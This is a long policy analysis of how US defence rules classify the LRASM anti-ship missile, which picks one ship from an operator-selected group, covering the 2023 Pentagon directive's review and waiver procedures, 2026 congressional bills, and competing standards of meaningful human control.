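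Gubrud wants a treaty to ban LRASM outright. For weapons that automate most of an attack but still wait for a person's approval, Gubrud proposes that an accountable operator deliberately make any choice between possible targets and any judgment that sensor data show the target someone selected earlier. That rule would forbid software from choosing a ship within the group. It would also require a working link to the operator late in the flight, which navies expect to lose in a war with a capable enemy.

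### The reply from Scharre and Horowitz

In a 2014 Politico article, Horowitz and Scharre accused some activists of blurring the line between "killer robots" and "smart weapons". They argued that banning both would be a mistake because precision-guided munitions had greatly reduced civilian casualties. This is a reason to keep guided missiles, but it does not show who selects the target, since an autonomous weapon could also spare civilians.

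In their 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz address Gubrud's point more directly. They argue that if having a seeker means that a weapon selects its own targets, then autonomous weapons have existed since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and the whole debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replies that the fuss is about the future. LRASM identifies ships and plans its own attack, and later weapons will do more. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to stop an arms race, but "autonomous" would then cover a huge range of weapons, and a treaty would need another way to identify the worrying ones.

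Scharre and Horowitz also proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to select and engage targets" that no person has specifically decided to attack. They would define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that a person has decided to attack. The reference to a human decision is meant to make clear that a missile's seeker does not select a target merely by homing in on it.

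Their wording also changes the test for an autonomous weapon from what it *can* do to what its users *intend* it to do. That would remove the overlap between the directive's two categories, and the flotilla missile would be simply semi-autonomous if its crews intended to use it only against groups they had selected. The Pentagon did not adopt the change and kept "can" in the 2023 text.

Gubrud thought the new wording clarified very little. Gubrud wrote that if a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a person nominates its target, even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might qualify, provided a human gave its orders. The example is a good warning against assuming that semi-autonomous weapons are safe. It is weaker as an objection to the classification, because a machine sent after one named person has received its target from someone else.

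Scharre and Horowitz also had a second condition for guided munitions, which the Terminator would fail. A guided munition must have little time or space to search, as HARM does in their comparison with the Harpy. The crew firing it therefore has a practical reason to select a target, as well as a rule requiring it.

However, the condition becomes less reassuring as missiles improve. A skeet has a few seconds to search, while LRASM has a range of hundreds of miles and software to sort through several ships when it arrives. The better a missile is at finding ships from poor information, the less its crew needs to know before firing. The limit then comes more from procedures and the cost of wasting a missile than from what the weapon can do.

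The dispute is partly about the word "decision". Scharre and Horowitz prefer not to apply it to weapons, because it "could raise murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". Gubrud answers that machines make decisions in an ordinary engineering sense, including when the evidence is uncertain. Gubrud seems right, since software that steers a missile towards one ship and away from another decides in the same modest sense that a chess program decides on a move. But calling this a decision doesn't make the missile autonomous under the directive, which lets semi-autonomous weapons prioritise targets that an operator has selected.

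Scharre and Horowitz suggest calling semi-autonomous weapons "human-targeted" and autonomous ones "self-targeted", meaning that the weapon itself chooses the specific target. These labels fit the flotilla case badly because they leave out groups. When an operator picks four ships and the missile picks one of them, the missile looks self-targeted, even though a person targeted the group. Their full definition mentions groups, so it still makes this missile semi-autonomous.

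### Weapons that search for a type of target

The Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, is the standard example of a weapon that selects its own targets. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found that it was the only loitering weapon in service that did so, and that Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Commentators have classed it as autonomous, but it is an Israeli weapon and the Pentagon does not seem to have classified it publicly.

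A weapon that searches for a type of target is not always autonomous, because a person may still select the individual targets. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, has a link that lets an operator pick the target. *Army of None* also describes a video from a DARPA research programme on cooperating drones, in which an operator draws a box on a map and orders a group of drones to search for anti-aircraft weapons and destroy them. The drones find possible targets, but the operator approves each one before they attack.

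A second video from the same programme shows two teams of aircraft setting out to attack a missile site that a person has chosen. When an unexpected, high-priority target appears, one team diverts to attack it without asking for permission, although a commander is supervising. Scharre regards the aircraft as semi-autonomous when they attack the original target and as supervised autonomous weapons when they attack the new one. By this distinction, a missile that moves from one ship to another within the operator's flotilla would still be semi-autonomous, but it would no longer be so if it turned towards a fifth ship.

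The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) is a more awkward comparison, because its crews did fire at a ship that someone had found. *Army of None* draws on an interview with Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s and called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could fly beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy. It could search for the ship if it had moved, but could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. Commanders might have accepted the risk of hitting the wrong ship in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but were unlikely to approve a launch otherwise.

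Like Work, Scharre and Horowitz class TASM as a weapon that selected its own targets. Yet a TASM attack resembles the one in the LRASM video. In both cases someone detects an enemy ship, a crew fires at it, and the missile searches the area the ship could have moved into. If LRASM is semi-autonomous and TASM was not, something other than this sequence has to explain the difference.

The most obvious possible reason to classify LRASM and TASM differently is that LRASM's software is supposed to tell the chosen ship from others, which TASM had no reliable way to do. But the directive's categories depend on the operator's role, so better software should not by itself move a missile from one category to the other.

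The two ideas are compatible if an operator's selection counts only when the missile can act on it. A TASM crew may have had one ship in mind, but the missile would have attacked many others, so the crew's selection only partly determined which ship it hit. LRASM's software matters because it can preserve the operator's choice until the end of the flight. On this view, a missile sent against a flotilla needs to tell the four ships from every other ship nearby, but not from one another. A missile that can't do this is closer to TASM than to the LRASM in the video.

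This explanation is inferred from the directive, which does not state it. It can't be checked against an official decision on TASM, because the missile left service before the directive existed. McGrath preferred a data link, telling Scharre, "You've got to talk to the missile." In McGrath's view, updates on the target's position would have made crews more willing to fire than a better search would.

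### The newest version

LRASM has changed since the Pentagon reportedly classed it as semi-autonomous. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) reports that the C-3 version has a range of about 1,000 miles, compared with 580 for the C-2. AI helps the C-3 plan its mission, distinguish between targets and coordinate attacks.

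The extra range makes it harder to keep track of the ships an operator selected. At the 500 knots assumed in the earlier examples, a 1,000-mile flight takes about an hour and three-quarters. A ship doing 30 knots could travel 52 nautical miles in that time. Without updates, the missile would have to search a much larger area than in the 24-minute attack, and that area could contain more ships that nobody had selected.

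Choosing within a group could become routine if weapons coordinate with each other. Work expected future weapons to share information about targets and organise their strikes after launch. If an operator fired four such missiles at four warships, software would choose which missile attacked which ship. This would resemble the skeets more closely than a single missile does, since the operator would want to hit the whole group. But if some missiles failed or enemy defences stopped them, software would also have to choose which ships to leave alone.

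The report on the C-3 doesn't explain what the missile's attack coordination involves. Several missiles could arrive at the same moment, or they could assign targets to one another. The Navy does not appear to have said publicly which it is, or whether it has classified the C-3 separately from earlier versions.

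## What does the label change for a missile programme?

The label mainly changes who has to approve a missile like LRASM. Suppose the Navy buys two batches of the same missile, with the same seeker and recognition software. It plans for crews to fire the first batch only at ships or flotillas that an operator has selected, so it labels that batch semi-autonomous. It plans for crews to send the second batch into an area to look for a class of destroyer, so it labels that batch autonomous. Under the 2023 directive, the Navy has to test both batches, train crews on them and have lawyers review them. But three senior Pentagon officials have to approve the autonomous missile before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. The semi-autonomous missile goes through the ordinary acquisition process with a written record of why it is exempt.

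### The two senior reviews

Three officials must all approve the missile at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

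The first review comes before formal development, which in a major programme begins at "Milestone B", after engineers have matured the main technologies. In a smaller programme, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the same phase. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests and experiments. The Navy could therefore build a prototype and fire it at target ships, as DARPA did with LRASM in 2013, before any senior official had to approve the weapon. The tests would give reviewers some evidence, but changing the design would be more expensive by then.

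At the first review, the Department of Defense requires the officials to verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the missile will stay within the intended time and area. They also check the missile's safety features and cybersecurity, the plans for testing it, and a preliminary legal review. If the missile uses AI, they check for plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

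The hardest requirement for a missile that searches for destroyers is probably that its selection logic and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The Navy would have to explain what the missile does when a neutral frigate is in the search area.

In the second review, the officials mostly check whether the Navy has done what it planned. They need to see test results from realistic conditions, finished training and procedures, a completed legal review, and a system for noticing changes in how and where crews use the missile. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the missile quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

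An approval can cover later versions unless their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. No equivalent rule applies to the semi-autonomous missile. The Navy could double the missile's range and replace its recognition software without a senior review, as long as it still intended crews to fire only at ships they had selected. The Navy would have to test the changes, but they could still weaken the operator's control over which ship the missile hits without changing the label.

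### What applies under either label

The directive sets these requirements for both missiles:

- The design has to allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
- The Navy has to verify the hardware and software and test the missile realistically, including against an enemy using countermeasures.
- The missile has to finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or get more input from an operator.
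- The controls have to make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the missile performs. They also have to show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
- Lawyers have to review the missile's consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war.
- The Navy has to certify that operators have the training to use it with appropriate care.

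Some of these fit a fire-and-forget missile awkwardly. Its controls can show the crew which ships they have selected and which ranking rule they have loaded, but only until launch. If the missile uses AI, the department's ethical principles also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. If "systems" means the missiles in the Navy's magazines, the Navy could meet this requirement by withdrawing a faulty batch from service. If it means a missile in flight, a weapon without a data link could not meet it. The directive does not settle which reading is right.

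The semi-autonomous missile gets some outside scrutiny. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who is independent of the services, approves operational test plans for major programmes and others the director oversees. But no group of senior officials has to consider the tests, the legal review and the selection logic together and decide whether the missile should go ahead.

The shared requirements therefore matter most for the semi-autonomous missile, which is exempt from the senior review. They were the main subject of Senator Gallego's letter of June 2026, in which he asked what would reduce the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. If a revision cut the testing rules but kept the senior review, three officials would still review the autonomous missile, while the semi-autonomous one would lose much of the protection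 it had.

Gallego also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians, so that host countries would restrict American bases or overflights. This danger has little to do with labels. In his letter, he asked whether the department had assessed it, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He sent a copy to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the senior reviewers.

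### Who decides the label

The directive does not name an official who assigns the label. It tells the secretaries of the military departments to submit any autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, so in practice the Navy makes the first decision about its own missile. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires a written record of each exemption. But the directive does not specify who signs the record or how much reasoning it must contain, and nobody outside the Navy has to agree with it.

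The semi-autonomous label saves a programme office two reviews, so the office has a reason to prefer it. But it also has a reason to be cautious, because if the label is wrong, the office could reach fielding and find that it needed an approval it had never sought.

An office unsure whether its weapon needs senior approval can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The group can also point out problems likely to arise in a review. Its advice is not binding, and it gives advice only when a service or defence agency asks, so a Navy office that felt sure of its label would not have to consult it.

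The Pentagon may discuss weapon systems informally more often than the directive requires. At a briefing in January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch and other civil society groups that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see how they fell under the directive.

### A missile that can also search for a type of ship

If the Navy intends crews to use an area-search mode, even rarely, the whole missile needs senior review. The Navy could seek approval for a missile with both modes, or remove the search mode and keep the exemption. If it later restored the mode with a software update, the update would need review, because the directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones.

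Suppose the Navy fielded the missile as semi-autonomous, but its planning software still accepts a ship class and a search area. During a war, a combatant commander believes that enemy destroyers are somewhere in a strait, but nobody has found them. The commander cannot order the search on their own authority because the missile's exemption doesn't cover it.

The quickest route the policy allows might be to send an aircraft to find a destroyer, have an operator select it, and fire the missile as a semi-autonomous weapon. Otherwise the commander needs the senior officials' approval or a waiver.

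A commander whose missiles had already been through review could order the search, as long as it fitted the missile's approval, testing and procedures. The autonomous label can therefore give commanders more freedom during a war, although the Navy needs more time beforehand.

### Other exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons are one of four exempt groups, and the other three exemptions probably would not apply to a missile meant to hunt destroyers. One covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a clear example.

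The last covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Its wording is looser because it doesn't mention local defence or a particular kind of attack. An anti-ship missile protecting a drone boat from approaching warships might conceivably qualify, if crewed warships count as "materiel targets" and the missile had a link that let an operator stop it in time. A fire-and-forget missile would not qualify, because an operator can't stop it after launch.

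An autonomous missile with no exemption can skip the senior review only with a waiver. Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". A combatant commander would have to persuade one of these officials to ask. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the Navy would still have to meet the requirements for testing, legal review and operator controls.

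The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver (text from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any successor directive.

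The notice comes after the waiver, so a commander could fire a missile before the committees knew about it. The law also does not require notice when a service decides that a weapon is exempt. If the Navy labelled its missile semi-autonomous, it would not need a waiver, and this law would not require it to tell Congress about the decision.

### Has anyone used the review?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in a joint analysis of the 2023 directive, called the waiver one of several "significant loopholes" carried over from 2012. They wrote that certain senior officials could waive the review. That slightly overstates those officials' power, since they can only request a waiver and the deputy secretary decides. But their larger complaint, that the process is hard for outsiders to see, is well supported.

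According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. LRASM prototypes had been flying since 2013, so the statement fits the reports that the Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous. At the 2023 briefing, the unnamed official declined to comment on individual systems when asked whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 policy. The Harvard clinic concluded that the department had apparently never used the review procedure.

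One possible explanation, which the Congressional Research Service gave in 2019, is that the Pentagon had not developed any weapon that needed review. Programme offices may instead have avoided designs that would need one, or they may have interpreted the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons broadly. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without the exemption records.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic ask for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, but both proposals concern weapons already labelled autonomous. For a missile that chooses one ship from a group, publishing the exemption records would be more useful. The two groups' analysis also raises the more relevant question of who decides whether a review is necessary.

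The two organisations also object to the review in principle, because it lets officials approve weapons that the organisations would ban. They suggest that the more detailed 2023 procedures could speed up development. That is plausible, because a programme manager who knows what reviewers want can plan for it. But the same detail also makes it harder to skip a safety question.

The Pentagon official answered some criticisms of the wording. Human Rights Watch thought the new definition of an unintended engagement was narrower. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden it, and the wording mostly supports that. The department also removed a reference to losing "control" of a weapon, which the official said was for technical accuracy and because people had asked how control differed from judgment.

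### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its annual defence bill, *S. 4784* (2026). Breaking Defense described them as codifying the Pentagon's review process. According to the Arms Control Association, they largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

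The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of the 2023 directive, but some of its changes would affect both missiles.

| | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Reviewers before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering |
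| Reviewers before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering, consulting the vice chairman |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode | No general exemption |
| Length of approval | No fixed period | Three years |
| Waiver | Whole senior review, for urgent military need | Updated legal review only |

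Without the exemption, the flotilla missile could be subject to the review. The bill keeps the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but does not define a semi-autonomous weapon, target selection or a specific target group. A missile that picks one of four ships arguably counts as autonomous under the bill, and the Navy could no longer cite the flotilla example to show that the operator had made the selection.

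The Navy could reply that the bill's exceptions are for "categories of autonomous weapon systems", so its drafters may have assumed that semi-autonomous weapons were outside the bill and needed no exemption. But the missile's recognition software might still need review, because the bill also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" in their own right.

The bill would also require a new review of weapons already in service that the Pentagon had exempted under the directive, "as if" they had never been deployed. If it covers weapons such as LRASM, the Navy would have to defend a classification whose reasoning it has never published. The bill would, however, treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too.

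The bill also requires a way for people to disengage or deactivate deployed weapons that behave in unintended or illegal ways. That would be hard to provide for a missile without a data link. After a review, however, the secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if it was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

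The committee's text has more than one source, so its definitions may differ from those in the Coons-Reed bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A missile would have to transmit such records before impact. The committee would also give the director of operational test and evaluation a larger role, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

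Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) emphasises the committee's proposed ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban would give legal force to a standard the directive already applies to both missiles, but it would not specify how much judgment is enough when a crew selects a flotilla.

Other bills would make the label matter less. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous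 or AI-enabled weapon.

The "or" might make general oversight enough, and a crew that selected four ships before launch could claim to have provided it. But for the first five years, the House bill would also require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. If a ship chosen by the missile's AI counted as an AI-generated target, a commander would need a working link to the missile to make that check after launch.

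None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text of the defence bill, is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Whether the Senate committee's review rules remain in that text has not been confirmed.

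## Does a person keep meaningful control when the missile chooses the ship?

A missile can qualify as semi-autonomous without satisfying people who want humans to control every attack. Their usual standard is *meaningful human control*, a phrase the directive does not use. Under most published tests of control, an operator who selects three known warships still controls the attack when the missile picks one of them. The main exception is the requirement that someone be able to intervene after launch, which a missile without a data link cannot meet. If a neutral ship may be sailing with the three, it is doubtful whether the attack meets many of the other conditions.

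### Control of the weapon and judgment about force

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control that meant. It called for meaningful control over each attack. One missile fired at a group of three ships is a single attack, so this demand does not by itself require a person to pick the ship.

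The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out control in name only. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

The campaign group Article 36 has also worried about weapons that lose contact with people. Its *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cites a report of weapons programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". A UN panel had described such weapons, used in Libya in 2020, as able to "fire, forget and find". An ordinary fire-and-forget missile also needs no connection after launch, so the new concern is that the weapon finds its own target. A crew that has located three warships and sent a missile after them has already done much of that finding.

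The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", differs from meaningful human control in two ways. First, a person can exercise judgment in deciding to use force without having control over what the weapon then does. A crew that studies three warships, weighs the risks and fires has exercised judgment, even if it can do nothing about the missile afterwards. Second, "appropriate" allows the required level to vary with the situation, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum for every attack. Neither phrase has an agreed definition.

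### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States explained its reasons most fully in a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, which it submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare and situation, so the standard has to be flexible. People have less time to make decisions when a ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile than when they plan a strike on a flotilla.

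The paper also argued that controlling a weapon is different from exercising judgment over force. An operator who reflexively approved whatever a weapon recommended might control its every function and still exercise little judgment. Roff and Moyes had used almost the same example to explain why control must be meaningful. Both sides therefore reject reflexive approval, but they disagree about whether "judgment" or "meaningful control" better rules it out.

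Another American argument is that automation can help a weapon do what its commander intended. A missile that steers itself may be more likely to hit the chosen ship than one guided by hand. This is a good argument for seekers and for software that confirms a chosen ship. It is weaker when the missile chooses a ship from the group, because the operator had no intention about which ship to hit beyond the rule the crew loaded.

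In its statements to the talks, the United States (2020) said the directive's definitions focus on whether people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". In a 2024 submission, it added that definitions based on technical criteria or "levels" of autonomy could become obsolete as technology advances. The focus on reliance gives a mixed result for the flotilla, because the crew relies on the missile to decide which of three ships to hit but not whom to attack.

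The United States has also doubted that new rules are needed. In a 2017 paper for the talks, it called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. A second U.S. paper from the same session, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), recommended identifying the characteristics of such weapons instead of negotiating a definition.

The American argument shows that hands-on control is not enough, but not that a minimum standard would be unworkable. Officials could call it appropriate to approve a group of ships on the open ocean and inappropriate to do so in a busy strait, without ever specifying the boundary between the two. Supporters of meaningful human control have a similar difficulty until they spell out what it requires, and several have tried to do so.

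### Three tests, applied to three warships

Suppose a patrol aircraft is tracking three enemy warships on an otherwise empty sea. The operator selects all three, loads a rule that ranks the largest first, and fires a missile with no data link. The missile has passed realistic tests, it destroys itself if it finds no acceptable target, and the crew understands how it ranks ships.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a short test in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), with three conditions:

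- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The attack on the three warships meets all three conditions, assuming, as the example does, that the testing and training were adequate. The operator consciously decided to attack ships that someone has found, and knows which one the missile will probably choose. The attack meets the information condition because every ship the missile might hit is an enemy warship. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which object is to be attacked. The crew can do the first three for all of the ships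 before launch, which leaves only the last to the missile.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes stricter limits. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* summarises them as bans on unpredictable systems and on targeting people, plus rules to ensure human control over other systems. Those rules have four parts:

- Limit the types of target. In August, the ICRC (2026) again recommended allowing only "military objectives by nature".
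- Limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale.
- Use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- Keep a person supervising it who can intervene and switch it off in time.

The crew can foresee that the missile will hit one of three enemy warships, but not with certainty which one. The missile is therefore predictable if they only have to foresee the kind of harm and its limits, but not if they have to foresee which ship it will hit. The ICRC has objected to autonomous weapons because they leave users unable to choose or know the specific target.

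The ban on targeting people probably does not apply, because the missile searches for ships, although the strike may kill many of the sailors aboard. A warship is military by nature, unlike a merchant ship that becomes a target because it is carrying weapons. The missile flies for 24 minutes, searches a small area and can attack only once. No civilians are nearby. But nobody can supervise the missile or intervene after launch, so it fails the condition that a person be able to do so, whether the operator selected three ships or one.

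The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), combines the two rival standards in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists five kinds of measures that states should use to ensure both.

The first measure is a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of the weapon's identification and selection functions, with due regard for ethics. Here, the commander can assess a hit on each of the three ships in advance. The second measure is to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. They can do so in this case because there are three possible targets and one warhead.

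The draft would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. A missile that applies a fixed rule to choose among three ships meets this requirement. Missiles that reassigned targets among themselves would be harder to judge, because their mission might be to attack the group of ships or to attack particular ships within it.

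States should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" makes this measure much easier to meet than the ICRC's condition. The missile in the example meets it because it has a self-destruct mechanism, although nobody could use that mechanism to save a ship after the missile had picked it. The last measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, which fits the example of three warships on an empty sea.

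### If a neutral ship may be present

Now suppose a neutral ship may have joined the three warships before the missile's seeker switches on, and the crew does not know whether it has. Everything else stays the same.

| Test | Condition | Three known warships | Neutral ship may be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Met | Met only if the crew knows of the risk |
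| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough information to ensure lawfulness | Met | In doubt |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Suitable design, testing and training | Met | Met only if tests covered similar neutral ships |
| Red Cross | Predictable effects | Arguable | In doubt |
| Red Cross | Does not target people | Met | Met |
| Red Cross | Targets are military by nature | Met | Depends on onboard recognition |
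| Red Cross | Limits on time, area and scale | Met | Met |
| Red Cross | No civilians or civilian objects present | Met | Not assured |
| Red Cross | Supervision and ability to intervene | Not met | Not met |
| UN draft | Command and human legal assessment | Met | In doubt |
| UN draft | Effects anticipated and controlled | Met | In doubt |
| UN draft | No significant change to the mission | Met | Met |
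| UN draft | Deactivation or self-destruction | Met | Met |
| UN draft | Defined perimeter, military objects only | Met | Depends on onboard recognition |

Nine of the fourteen verdicts weaken, mostly because it is no longer certain that every ship the missile could choose is a lawful target. With three known warships, the operator could leave the choice to the missile because any choice was lawful. Now the missile may also have to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

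The missile's ability to destroy itself does little to help, because it protects a neutral ship if the software finds no match but not if the software wrongly accepts that ship as a target. A data link could help more if the missile sent back an image clear enough for a person to recognise the mistake, and early enough for them to act.

The type of neutral ship also matters. A neutral merchant ship is a civilian object, so its presence would break the Red Cross's condition. A neutral navy's frigate is not a civilian object, but it is still not a lawful target unless it has joined the fighting. It may look more like an enemy warship than a merchant ship does, so a rule that covered only civilian traffic would not guard against one of the most likely mistakes.

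"May be present" covers a wide range of risks. In the earlier example of a busy sea, a late position update and recognition software together cut the chance of a false match to under 0.1%. None of the three tests specifies how low the risk has to be. A crew with a risk that low has a much better claim to control than one firing on a position 24 minutes old, but both would have to admit that a neutral ship might be present.

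### Is approving the group enough?

Some people think a person who approves an attack on a group has exercised all the control that matters. Robert Work's defence of submunitions is close to this view. On this view, the person decides whom to attack, when and with what, and the missile carries out a decision that covers every ship in the group. The operator doesn't need to have a particular ship in mind, just as an artillery crew firing at a platoon doesn't need to have a particular soldier in mind.

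The most serious problem with this view is that an operator can approve a group without knowing how its members differ. One ship in a flotilla might be burning, unable to fight and trying to surrender, and another might be holding captured merchant sailors. An operator who approved "the flotilla" from a few dots on a screen may never have considered either one. A defender can reply that commanders already have a duty to find out what they are attacking, and that approving a group does not excuse them from it. This is reasonable, but it means the approval counts as control only if someone has checked the members.

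On a narrower view, approving the group is enough only when every ship in it is a lawful target and the operator would accept a hit on any of them. The missile can then change which ship is hit, but it can't cause a result the operator would have refused. This view fits the tests best, since nearly all their conditions are met for three known warships and most are harder to meet when a neutral ship may be present.

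The main difficulty is that the choice between lawful targets can still matter legally. Sari points to Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. When several military objectives would give a similar advantage, the article requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. If a ferry is passing close to one of three similar destroyers, all three may be lawful targets, but an attacker bound by this rule should not choose among them by size. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and these rules apply at sea mainly when an attack may affect civilians on land. Even where the rule does not apply, a careful commander would want to avoid endangering the ferry.

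The crew can partly solve this by leaving the ship near the ferry out of the group, or by loading a rule that puts it last. Neither helps if the ferry moves during the flight, but that danger comes more from the delay between the decision and the impact than from letting the missile choose within the group. An operator who picked a single destroyer would have the same problem, because the ferry could move next to that ship. If the missile's rule ignores ferries and each ship is equally likely to have one alongside, letting the missile choose does not make a hit near a ferry more likely.

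The strictest view is that a person must approve the particular ship. Gubrud's proposal would require this, and the ICRC's objection about not knowing the specific target also supports it. One argument for this view concerns responsibility. If the missile hits one ship out of three, someone should be able to explain why that crew died and the others did not. "We loaded a rule that preferred the largest" would explain the choice, while "the software scored it highest" would explain it poorly. Sari also notes that the International Criminal Court has defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". This definition makes selection part of directing an attack, though the court was describing what people do, not setting a rule for missiles.

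Older homing missiles are a problem for the view that a person must approve each ship. When a crew fired an early radar-guided missile at three ships sailing together, the seeker might lock on to whichever gave the strongest echo or came into view first. The crew could not have known which ship that would be, and often could not set a preference. They had less control than an operator who can tell a missile to prefer the destroyer, so if a person must approve each ship, their attacks lacked meaningful control too. Horowitz and Scharre argued that any standard of control should consider how people have used weapons in the past.

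Someone who wants a person to approve each ship can reply that long use does not prove those attacks were under control. They can add that most older missiles had a shorter range, so their crews usually had to know more about what was in front of them. They can also argue that a preference can be easier for an enemy to exploit than a chance result. An enemy that learns a missile always picks the largest ship can put a large decoy beside its flotilla or sail close to a large merchant ship.

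These are good reasons to worry about long-range missiles and predictable software, but they do not show that people had more control when the choice of ship was left to chance. A seeker that took the strongest echo also followed a rule, though a cruder one that nobody aboard had chosen.

Requiring a person to approve each ship also has a practical drawback. The person needs a working link and a usable picture in the last minutes of the flight, when jamming is most likely. With only a few seconds to look at a blurred infrared image, they could become the button-presser that both Article 36 and the United States reject. A supporter could accept this drawback and require the missile to break off when the link fails. The Navy would then lose some attacks on three plainly hostile warships, even though its commanders did not mind which one the missile chose.

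### How the UN talks treated a selected group

States have argued over much the same question in Geneva, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text.

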